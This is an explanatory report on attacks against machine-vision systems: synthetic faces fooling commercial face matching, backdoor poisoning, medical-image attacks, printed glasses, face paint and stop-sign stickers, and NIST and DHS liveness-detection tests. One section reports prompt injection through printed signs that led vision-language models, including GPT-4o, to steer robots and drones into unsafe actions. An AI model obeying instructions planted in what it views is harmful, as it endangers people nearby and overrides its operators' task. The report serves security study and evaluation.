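- Random changes find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.
- Some pictures survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

Each of these suggests a weak attack, because a white-box attacker who can change the picture without limit could replace it with one from another category. The supplier should also let outsiders test the model.

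### Face verification and commercial services

Amazon's face comparison service returns a confidence score for each pair of faces. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) used these scores to produce synthetic faces that the service matched to a chosen person. They counted an attempt as successful only if the synthetic face also had a characteristic the person lacked, such as being of the other sex.

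In the main experiment, the attack succeeded in 67% to 94% of cases at the service's default threshold of 0.80. At 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the success rate ranged from 0% to 13.7%. In another experiment, with photographs of celebrities, the attack succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases at the default and 9% to 41% at 0.99. An operator who keeps the default therefore takes a much larger risk, although the stricter threshold did not stop every attack.

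In the same study, attacks that relied on transfer alone, without any queries to Amazon, had a success rate of 24% to 48% at the default threshold on one photo collection and practically zero on another. The version with queries needed scores for only 100 comparisons per target. These comparisons were fixed in advance, so an operator could not detect the attack by looking for attempts that build on earlier answers. But the attacker also had to collect scores for about 100 × 100 pairs of faces once beforehand.

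Such different faces can match because an embedding reduces a face to a limited set of numbers. Kim and colleagues argue that faces with a shared characteristic fill a slice of the embedding space. If the space has d dimensions and the slice has k, the squared similarity between a random embedding and the nearest point in the slice averages k/d. With d = 512 and k = 128, the similarity is about 0.5. The City Sentinel prototype, with its threshold of 0.35, would report a match, while the Drishti prototype, at 0.72, would not. Raising the threshold on a finished model rejects more genuine users, so the researchers trained a prototype for a stricter threshold from the start. This cut the attack's success by more than 80%.

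The researchers also tried the attack on dating apps, using their own faces. They uploaded synthetic profile pictures that looked like somebody else, took the live face check as themselves and received verification badges. A romance scammer could use this method to get a verified profile with a misleading picture, but it did not give the researchers access to another person's account.

A login that allows only a few attempts and reveals no scores is harder to attack. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this case using master faces, which are synthetic faces designed to match as many people as possible. Earlier master faces had done no better than random strangers' faces against modern systems. The new method assumes the attacker knows which commercial service the login uses and can buy access to the same one. The researchers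 tested the new faces against open-source systems and systems built on Amazon's service.

With 5 to 30 attempts, the attack faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as random strangers at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. Thirty random strangers have about a 0.3% chance of a match at the first rate and 0.03% at the second, so even if the largest multipliers apply, the attacker's chance per account is only about 2.4% or 0.3%. That is a modest risk for one customer but a serious one for a bank if an attacker can try thousands of accounts. The bank would need to detect attempts spread over many accounts as well as limit attempts on each one.

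These numbers measure only matching. Paik and colleagues model a login as a comparison with a threshold, without PAD, so an attacker would still have to get the synthetic face past any liveness check. Hiding scores in the bank's own app would not prevent the attack, because the attacker gets the scores from a separate account with the service provider.

### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who can tamper with the training data (poisoning) can plant a backdoor in the model. The model then behaves normally unless the image contains a trigger, such as a certain pattern or pair of glasses.

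Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in face recognition models in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They added pictures of people with a trigger to the training data and labelled them all as one target person. The model learned to associate the trigger with the target, so it identified other people with the trigger as the target. About 50 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate above 90%, and the attacker did not need to know the model or the rest of the training data.

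An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, because none of the test pictures contains the trigger. A buyer therefore has reason to ask where the training pictures and any ready-made model came from. The experiment does not show how often the attack would succeed against a typical bank login, because its models assigned faces to people in the training data, whereas a bank compares embeddings of customers who were not in that data.

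### Altering photographs for privacy

Some researchers have turned these methods into privacy tools. In an approach known as cloaking, people subtly alter their photographs before posting them, to try to stop a company that collects the pictures from using them to recognise those people later.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) released a tool called *Fawkes* and reported that it prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how a company trained its model. They also reported 100% protection in tests against commercial services of the time. Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) released *LowKey*, which alters the photographs that a company would store in its database, and reported that it reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

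Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a person cannot change the alteration after posting a photograph, but the company can keep the file and wait for a better model. They showed that later models could undo the protection of photographs collected earlier, even if the company did nothing specifically to defeat cloaking. A company that wanted to defeat cloaking could run the public tool on its own pictures and train a model to ignore or detect the alterations.

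The reply undermines the promise of lasting protection that people posting photographs need, but it does not refute the original measurements, which concerned the models available at the time. Newer tools face the same problem. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports consistently high average confidence scores when two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, compared its edited faces with another identity. These results cannot show how later models will handle the same files, and a high average does not show how many pictures passed the services' thresholds.

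### Medical images

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that the person who supplies a medical image may benefit from a wrong answer. If an insurer pays for a treatment only when software finds a disease in a scan, a doctor or clinic could profit by altering the scan. Some health care providers already choose billing codes that bring in more money, and the researchers expected similar pressure to alter images once payments depended on algorithms.

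In a 2018 study, Finlayson and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and skin cancer in close-up photographs. White-box attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to practically zero.

It is less clear whether anyone would use such an attack, since a dishonest clinic could submit another patient's scan or exaggerate the diagnosis without knowing anything about machine learning. An adversarial example does have an advantage over these frauds, because the altered scan still looks like the right patient's and may pass a visual check. But the argument identifies an incentive and is not evidence that anyone has acted on it. Finlayson and colleagues also considered the drawbacks of acting too early. One measure they discussed was storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, which would reveal any later change to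 the file.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that medical classifiers could be easier to fool than classifiers of everyday pictures, but that simple detectors separated attacked images from normal ones very well. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too, as happened with many of the defences above.

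In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) tested whether attacks built on one model (the surrogate) also fool another (the target). The attacks worked less well when the two models had different training data, but much better when both had been pretrained on ImageNet. Developers commonly start from ImageNet models, so outsiders may know something useful for attacking a medical product.

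Human review offers only partial protection. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used software to add or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. The alterations changed the classifier's diagnosis in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five radiologists recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Because the alterations changed what the images appeared to show, the result does not show how well radiologists would notice changes of one or two brightness steps.

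### Exact control of the pixels

In all these experiments, the attacker sets the exact value of every pixel that reaches the model, which a person standing in front of a camera cannot do. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) describes how, before the software analyses a pattern worn on the face, the lens distorts it, the sensor adds noise, the camera adjusts the colours and compression discards detail. Patterns that don't account for these steps lose much of their effect.

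Digital results therefore apply most directly to systems that accept image files, such as a medical scan sent to an insurer or a profile picture uploaded to a website. But these systems may resize or compress the file, which would weaken a very small change to the image.

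## Physical experiments: glasses, patches and altered signs in the laboratory

In a physical experiment, researchers alter a real object or a person's appearance, photograph it and give the photograph to a model. They have fooled models this way with printed glasses, face paint, stickers on stop signs and signs with misleading words. Most of these experiments tested a model on its own, so the results show that an attack can still work when photographed, but not how often it would defeat a complete product.

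### Why small changes get lost

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured how much printing distorts a pattern. By editing digital images directly, they made a face recognition model fail every time with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel of the face. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps per pixel, about 13 times as large as the change used in the digital attack.

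A moving camera adds further problems for the attacker. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that the distance and angle between a car's camera and a road sign change constantly, and that lighting, weather and dirt also affect the picture. The camera may not register very small changes to the sign. The attacker also cannot control the background, which many digital attacks alter along with the object.

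### Optimising for many views

An attacker can get around these problems with a pattern that works fairly well in many conditions instead of perfectly in one. Suppose pattern A fools a classifier 95% of the time from 5 metres away but only 5% of the time from 10 or 20 metres, while pattern B fools it 60% of the time from all three distances. An attacker who tests patterns only at 5 metres would choose A, but one who averages the results from all three distances would choose B, because A's average is only 35%.

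Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, describe it as the standard way to make physical attacks. Eykholt and colleagues used this version for road signs:

min over δ of λ‖M · δ‖ + P(δ) + E₍ₓ∼V₎ [ J(θ, x + T(M · δ), y*) ]

- δ is the change to the sign, and M is a mask that confines it to chosen parts of the sign's surface.
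- x is a picture of the sign drawn from V, a collection of views. The collection contains real photographs from different distances and angles, as well as copies with altered brightness or position.
- T fits the change to each view, for example by rotating it when the sign is rotated.
- J is the loss, as in the earlier formulas, but calculated for y*, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A low average (E) over the views therefore means that the model leans towards that answer in most of them.
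- ‖M · δ‖ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much the size counts. P(δ) is larger when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

A pattern that works under all these conditions must be strong enough for a camera to detect, so people can usually see it too. Eykholt and colleagues designed theirs to look like graffiti, which drivers tend to ignore. Most robustness scores measure resistance only to small changes, which excludes both these patterns and the glasses discussed earlier.

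### Printed glasses

Sharif and colleagues used an early form of this method for face recognition. They searched for a pattern for glasses frames that worked across many photographs of the wearer, then printed it and attached it to real frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in white-box attacks on two models, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Both models had been trained to recognise the wearers.

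The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Evasion succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. The 80% came from a wearer who needed larger frames because normal-sized ones had failed completely against the smaller model. The researchers suspect the model associated glasses with him, because he was the only person who wore them in its training pictures.

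For impersonation, the researchers assigned each wearer a random target for each model. They counted successes first without a threshold, then with a minimum probability for accepting a match.

| Model | Wearer | Success without a threshold | Success with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% |
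| 143 people | B | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% |

Each row describes one person in one session, so the table covers six trials, and the percentages are too uncertain to use as general success rates. They do show how much success depends on the pairing of attacker and target. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a success rate of one in six may be enough against a system that allows unlimited attempts. If the attempts were independent, five would give an attacker about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. But at the stricter setting, none of the photographs in those two rows would have passed.

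The larger model's threshold was loose by a bank's standards. It accepted 0.4% of impostors who made no effort to deceive it, 40 times the FMR of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier examples. When the researchers raised the threshold until no such impostor passed, the model recognised only 41% of genuine users. Both models also chose from a short fixed list of people, which a bank login does not do.

The experiment did not include presentation attack detection (PAD). Because the wearer is a live person with a mostly uncovered face, a check designed to spot paper or screens might miss the glasses, but this would need to be tested. Sharif and colleagues also attacked the commercial service Face++ without knowing its parameters. All four impersonations succeeded, but the researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally rather than wearing them in front of a camera.

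### From hats to face paint

Glasses cover a small part of the face, about 6.5% of the picture in most of these tests. Wei and colleagues describe later attacks that covered larger areas, using stickers on hats, patches on the skin, printed masks and patterns of light projected onto the face. Other work tried to make the attack less obvious. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the group behind the printed glasses extended its method so that a pattern could meet several goals at once, such as fooling the model and looking like ordinary eyewear.

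Wei and colleagues note that people have to wear adversarial glasses and patches in public, so an attack that draws attention may be useless however well it fools the software. A product may also filter noise from an image before analysing it, which can remove an adversarial patch.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested a simpler disguise for avoiding surveillance, stripes or chevrons in face paint. They wanted one pattern that would work on any face and against unknown models. They painted 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds and photographed them in five poses and at two distances, taking 1,120 photographs. They then used ten face recognition models to check whether photographs showed the same person. For comparison, they also painted a random pattern on the volunteers. They had earlier used an image generator to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 other people.

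| Pattern | Average accuracy, generated images | Average accuracy, painted volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Optimised stripes, limited colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Optimised chevrons, any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the models averaged 99.5% accuracy on the volunteers. The random pattern lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and the optimised chevrons by 19.3, so most of the effect came from the pattern's design rather than the paint itself. The effect was much smaller on the volunteers than in the generated images. Part of the gap may be because the volunteers' photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, which makes recognition easier. The three patterns ranked in the same order in both tests, so simulation may still help researchers choose which designs to try on people.

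The averages hide large differences between models. With the chevrons, the weakest model was 48.7% accurate and the strongest was 97.2% accurate. A person in a crowd would not know which model the operator uses.

The researchers set the models' thresholds using the same volunteers' unpainted photographs. A watchlist camera needs a stricter threshold, so the paint might work better against it than these figures suggest. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think a strict threshold may be the reason, but they do not report how many volunteers had this problem, and another part of the phone's check could have caused the failures.

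This experiment also did not include PAD. PAD matters less for evasion, since many surveillance cameras lack it, but it is central to impersonation. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that an earlier attack with a 3D-printed textured mask can evade both recognition and PAD. Standardised tests with prints and masks are a better way to establish how often that happens.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They attacked two classifiers they had built, one for American road signs, which got 91% of ordinary test pictures right, and one for German signs, which got 95.7% right. In some tests they covered the whole sign with a printed poster that looked like a stop sign, and in others they added only black and white stickers. They photographed the sign from fixed positions at various distances and angles, then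 filmed it from a car driving towards it.

| Alteration | Classifier | Success from fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% of video frames |
| Stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% of video frames |

These results are stronger than those for the glasses in one respect, because distance, angle and light varied much more. A car that relied on the majority of frames would still have misread the sign. However, the attacks were white-box, the researchers altered very few signs, and the classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign. The car only carried the camera and did not act on the classifications, so the 84.8% measures how often the classifier was wrong, not how often a self-driving car would have ignored a stop sign.

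### The dispute over moving cameras

Earlier experiments had photographed each printed picture only once, from close by. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) doubted that such attacks mattered on the road, arguing in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from many distances and would read it correctly in most frames. They tested a classifier and an object detector, which has to find the sign in a scene before naming it. They printed 130 pictures of stop signs in four versions, one clean and three altered by different attacks, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

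The attack that worked best on the detector at 0.5 metres had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% and 28%. This supports the objection, but only weakly, because the detector missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. The classifier results were also mixed, and one attack became stronger with distance. The classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the clean ones at 0.5 metres, but only 7% and 30% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues explained that the patterns made for the classifier were coarser and therefore easier to see from further away.

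None of these attacks had been optimised over several distances. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could make an example that worked in most viewing conditions. Eykholt and colleagues used stickers to show that this was possible for classifiers. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Athalye and colleagues also produced examples that remained effective in real-world conditions.

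The objection then narrowed to detectors, which Eykholt and colleagues had not studied; they had attacked only classifiers. They shared their data with the sceptics, whose next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported that the altered signs did not fool common detectors. Two months later, three of the original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their own examples, including physical objects, fooled two widely used detectors but required large changes.

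Moving cameras therefore defeat attacks designed for a single view but not physical attacks in general. Success against a classifier is also weak evidence that an attack would work on a detector, and self-driving cars use detectors more often than plain classifiers, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Cars also track objects from frame to frame, so one wrong reading does not necessarily change what they do. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made ones. Determining whether any of these attacks work on cars that people can buy requires tests of commercial traffic-sign recognition.

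### Misleading words on signs

Some experimental robots, drones and cars use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Given an image of a street, the model might output "stop" or "turn left", and the vehicle's controls carry out the command. Because the model can read text in images, an attacker can put an instruction on a sign. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in material that the model was only supposed to examine.

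Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), tested such signs on a small robot vehicle. They placed another vehicle in its path, so the right answer was to stop, and put up a printed sign telling the robot to proceed. They tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, whose parameters are public. The table gives the share of cases in which each model told the robot to proceed.

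| Model | No sign | Sign on the vehicle ahead | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o included the risk that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but then used the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The attacker does not need the model's parameters but must know the vehicle's task and the standing instructions its model receives, and must be able to test signs on the same model. Burbano and colleagues searched for wording and colours that worked across a set of pictures, much as Eykholt and colleagues had averaged over views. In a simulation where a drone had to choose a roof to land on, signs designed for one picture fooled GPT-4o 84% of the time on that picture but only 48% of the time in new scenes. Signs designed for many pictures fooled it 73% of the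 time on those pictures and 71% of the time in new scenes.

In another simulation, the drone flew a complete approach towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof marking it as safe. It then landed among the debris in 92% of runs. This test is closer to real use than the stop-sign experiments because the wrong answer led to a wrong action, though only in a simulator.

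The percentages in the robot experiment come from the model's answers to photographs taken under various conditions, so they are not collision rates. The comparison photographs had no sign, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of an unexpected object. In the simulated landing test, though, a sign with badly chosen words fooled GPT-4o only 6% of the time, which suggests that the words matter most. InternVL2.5 also made many mistakes without any attack, giving the attacker's preferred answer in a simulated driving test 29% of the time with no sign, compared with 55% with one.

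Both models date from 2024 and neither was trained specifically for driving, so newer or specialised models may behave differently. The vehicle had no filter for suspicious text, which would be the nearest equivalent of PAD here. Burbano and colleagues suggest developing such filters and training models to resist misleading signs. However, they argue that a vehicle cannot ignore all text, because it has to understand temporary signs and road workers. They also argue that it cannot accept instructions only from a list of trusted people, because it will meet strangers with legitimate instructions on public streets. They conclude that the model must judge whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. The experiment does not show whether a separate obstacle sensor with control of the brakes would have stopped the vehicle anyway.

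## Standardised tests of liveness detection

Most of the face attacks in the previous section had to fool only a recognition model. Remote identity checks usually add presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection. Passive PAD judges an image or video after capture. Active PAD asks the user to respond, for example by blinking or turning their head, or changes the scene during capture, such as by flashing lights.

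NIST and the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have each compared many presentation attack detection (PAD) systems, testing them all under the same rules. The best systems stopped nearly every attack that used a print, a screen or a silicone mask. Other attacks often got through, and results varied enormously between suppliers. Several systems that stopped attacks well also turned away many genuine users.

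### How the standard counts errors

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test presentation attack detection (PAD) and report the results. It defines two error rates for PAD. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD wrongly passes, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that it wrongly flags. The standard also defines a rate for the whole system, matching and PAD together. This is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impersonation attacks that the system accepts.

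Suppose testers present 1,000 masks, PAD passes 50 of them, and the face matcher accepts 30 of those 50 as the intended victim. The APCER is 5% and the IAPAR is 3%. A tester can't work out the IAPAR by multiplying rates from separate tests of PAD and matching, because a mask realistic enough to pass PAD may also resemble the victim more closely than the average mask does. The IAPAR can also be low even when PAD is weak, if the masks were poor likenesses.

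The 2023 edition of the standard added a mandatory figure called RIAPAR. According to ID R&D, a PAD supplier, this figure is the IAPAR plus the share of genuine users the system rejects, and it gives suppliers a reason to test at a threshold that balances security and convenience. If the system in the example also rejects 6% of genuine users, its RIAPAR is 9%. A system that accepts 8% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users has the same RIAPAR, so a buyer still needs both rates.

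PAD software gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, had algorithms score images from −1 (certainly genuine) to 1 (certainly an attack). For a threshold T, N genuine images with scores b and P attacks with scores p, the error rates are

BPCER(T) = (1/N) × Σ H(bᵢ − T)

APCER(T) = 1 − (1/P) × Σ H(pᵢ − T)

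H equals 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts the images that the algorithm flags. In one example, five genuine images score −0.9, −0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and five attacks score −0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0 misses one attack and flags two genuine images, so the APCER is 20% and the BPCER is 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 misses two attacks and flags no genuine images, so the APCER rises to 40% and the BPCER falls to 0%.

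A supplier can lower either the APCER (the share of attacks accepted as genuine) or the BPCER (the share of genuine users flagged as attacks) by letting the other rise. To compare algorithms fairly, Ngan and colleagues fixed one rate at 1% and reported the other. They suggest fixing the BPCER for uses such as border gates, where nearly everyone is genuine and delays are a serious problem, and fixing the APCER for uses such as bank accounts, where fraud is costly.

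An algorithm's rank can depend heavily on whether testers fix the BPCER or the APCER. One algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images, and the testers counted every failure as an alarm, so no threshold could bring its BPCER down to 1%. It therefore tied for last place on one type of attack, with an APCER of 100%. With the APCER fixed at 1% instead, it ranked first of the 82 algorithms, flagging 6.9% of genuine images.

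### NIST's comparison of 82 algorithms

Forty-five developers submitted the 82 algorithms, which were prototypes of passive PAD, in early 2023. NIST ran them on about 20,000 images of nine types of attack and about 21,000 images of genuine users. It kept all the images secret so that developers could not train on them.

NIST also withheld the names of the attack types that few or no developers could detect well, although descriptions of all of them were already public. Withholding the names discourages developers from tuning their software to the test, but it also prevents buyers from judging whether the hardest types to detect resemble the attacks their service is likely to face.

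NIST tested all 82 algorithms on detecting impersonation, using five of the nine attack types. The table gives the best result for each type, and these results often come from different algorithms.

| Impersonation attack | Images | Lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Lowest BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Print or screen, cropped | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
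| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 20.0% |

These attacks could still sometimes work, despite the zeros. Even if the 207 mask images were independent, a system that missed 1.4% of such masks on average would have a 5% chance of missing none of them.

The typical algorithm was also far worse than the best. At a BPCER of 1%, only ten of the 82 algorithms detected more than half of the Type 1 attacks.

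Results for one algorithm show why testers report each attack type separately. At a single threshold, it missed no prints or screens, 2% of silicone masks, 10% of Type 1 attacks, and 42% each of Type 4 and Type 7 attacks. Averaging the five types equally gives 19%, which hides these differences, and a real attacker would choose whichever type worked best.

Only 27 algorithms had a separate function for detecting evasion. On the same 619 images of Type 4 attacks, the best of them missed 62%. One algorithm missed 13% of these images when used to detect impersonation and 63% when used to detect evasion. A good impersonation result therefore does not reliably predict how PAD would perform at a casino entrance, where a banned visitor tries not to be recognised.

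#### Cropped images and combined algorithms

Most of the print and screen images showed the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands. Ngan and colleagues cropped the same images to remove these clues, and every algorithm made more errors. Four algorithms had missed none of the uncropped attacks at a BPCER of 1%. After cropping, three of them missed between 0.5% and 2.8%, and the fourth dropped out of the top ten, so it missed roughly 6% or more.

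Many algorithms had probably learned to detect hands and edges as well as signs of paper or a screen in the face itself. A test with uncropped images may therefore overstate how well they protect a service that crops each picture to the face before checking it.

Combining algorithms lowered the miss rate. Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four strong algorithms and applied one threshold to the total, so a high score from one could make up for a low score from another. At a BPCER of 1%, the combination missed 0.4% of Type 1 impersonation attacks, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm. For Type 4, the miss rate fell only from 13% to 10%.

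For evasion, the combination did worse than the best single algorithm on two types of attack. It missed 15% of cropped prints and screens, compared with 6% for the best single algorithm, and 4% of an undisclosed type that one algorithm had detected every time. NIST also picked the four algorithms after seeing their results on these images, so the gain on new attacks could be smaller. Based on NIST's speed test, running the four impersonation algorithms one after another would take about 11 seconds per image.

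Video did not help consistently. One algorithm's APCER fell from 3% with still images to 1% with video, while another's rose from 1% to 4%. NIST had only 79 impersonation attacks on video, so one missed attack changes the rate by more than a percentage point.

#### What NIST left out

NIST ran a technology test on stored images, so it did not measure how people use a camera or how many attempts they need. It excluded active PAD and hardware such as depth sensors and infrared lights. A phone that combines several of these defences could do much better than the table suggests. The test also excluded injection attacks, which bypass the camera. The results apply most directly to services that receive a finished picture, such as a passport office that accepts photographs taken in a shop.

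The algorithms are also more than three years old, so their ranking is a poor guide to current products. Performance again varied between attack types in newer tests.

### The Homeland Security tests

DHS has run two rounds of tests at the Maryland Test Facility. They cover the three parts of a remote identity check: validating an identity document, matching a selfie to the document's photograph, and PAD. DHS published the PAD results under aliases, so a product's name is known only if its supplier revealed it.

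#### The 2024 demonstration

DHS selected six active and 15 passive PAD systems for the earlier round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* says that DHS recruited 660 people and carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that DHS set a benchmark of 3% for both the BPCER and the APCER, and divided the attacks into three classes, A to C, in order of sophistication.

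Volunteers used the active systems live on iPhones and Android phones, which gave 12 combinations of system and phone type. Ten of the 12 met the APCER benchmark for the simplest attacks (class A), but only six met it for classes B and C. None met the BPCER benchmark, with rates ranging from 3.5% to 58.6%. The typical system passed 85% of genuine users.

Nine of the 15 passive systems met the BPCER benchmark, but fewer than half of the passive results met the APCER benchmark. More sophisticated attacks again defeated more systems. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of prints and screens, although the median miss rate for these simple attacks was 2% and nearly all the leading algorithms in NIST's test had detected them.

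The active systems failed to pass 20% of genuine users over 45, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. DHS did not find consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone in these systems. NIST had also found no obvious pattern by race or sex, but had not looked at age.

Errors add up when a service combines several checks. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that DHS considered more than 3,000 combinations of the systems in its demonstration, and only 5% of them verified at least 90% of legitimate users. For example, if a document check passes 90% of genuine users, a face matcher 99% and an active PAD system 85%, about 76% pass all three, assuming the errors are independent.

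#### The 2025 rally

DHS followed with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, and its PAD results came out in 2026. Six active and 12 passive systems took part. DHS relaxed the BPCER limit to 5% and set stricter goals for systems that did better than the minimum. The table combines systems that met only the limit with those that met the goal, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports them.

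| Requirement | Active systems (of 6) | Passive systems (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER limit | 2 | 8 |
| APCER limit | 3 | 1 |

Of the 11 passive systems that failed the APCER limit, only two came close to it. Two of the 18 systems, one active and one passive, met every limit, including those for speed and, for active systems, user satisfaction. Paravision supplied the passive system. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had met all the PAD thresholds, which identifies it as the supplier of the active one.

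The two columns come from different kinds of test. Active systems were tested on live users, who may misunderstand an instruction or move too soon. Passive systems received images the testers had already collected, so their BPCER leaves out problems at the camera. This difference probably explains part of the BPCER gap between the two groups. It also weakens Paravision's claim that passive PAD is no longer the weaker option. Paravision's own system did very well, but the other 11 passive systems missed too many attacks.

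More sophisticated attacks are not always harder for a given system to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports on one active and one passive system entered by the supplier Aware. Aware said that its passive system blocked every class C attack, but it exceeded the overall APCER limit, so it must have missed some simpler attacks. Its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B. As in NIST's test, the systems differed in which attacks they missed.

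Suppliers chose which results to publicise. Incode said it ranked among the top performers because its passive system had the second-lowest APCER and met the limits for BPCER and speed. It did not mention that the system had failed the APCER limit, which only Paravision's passive system met. A buyer should ask for a system's alias and look up all its results.

### Genuine users in poor light

DHS's demonstration used well-lit pictures for passive PAD, and staff guided the volunteers. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems under more realistic conditions in the study of genuine users described in the opening section. Seven of the nine kept the BPCER below 3% on every phone in office light, but only one did in low light.

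Automatic capture, in which an app gave the instructions and chose when to take the picture, also caused problems, even in good light. Only four of the nine systems flagged fewer than 3% of volunteers on every phone. One system had flagged nobody when staff guided the volunteers, but flagged between 5% and 21% with automatic capture, depending on the phone.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the error counts to separate these effects from differences between suppliers and phones. Low light multiplied the odds of a false alarm by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. A typical system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. In the model, the choice of phone also appeared to matter almost as much as the choice of supplier, so a test on one or two phones may miss serious problems.

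The suppliers had configured their systems for a BPCER of 1%, and many missed that target once conditions changed. The study included no attacks, so it did not measure how lighting affects the APCER. Howard and colleagues still warn that an operator receiving complaints from genuine users may loosen the threshold for everyone, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

### What the error rates mean for a service

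IDEMIA's active system in the 2025 rally had an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%. If a bank used it for 100,000 identity checks, 100 of which were attacks, the system would miss about 3 attacks and wrongly flag about 4,800 of the 99,900 genuine users. Only about 2% of the roughly 4,900 alarms would be real attacks.

The next table uses the same assumptions for two other systems from the rally. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Identy.io's active system had an APCER of 0%, the lowest of all 18 systems, but a BPCER of 6%.

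| System | APCER | BPCER | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% | about 2 | fewer than 500 |
| IDEMIA (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | about 3 | about 4,800 |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% | none expected | about 6,000 |

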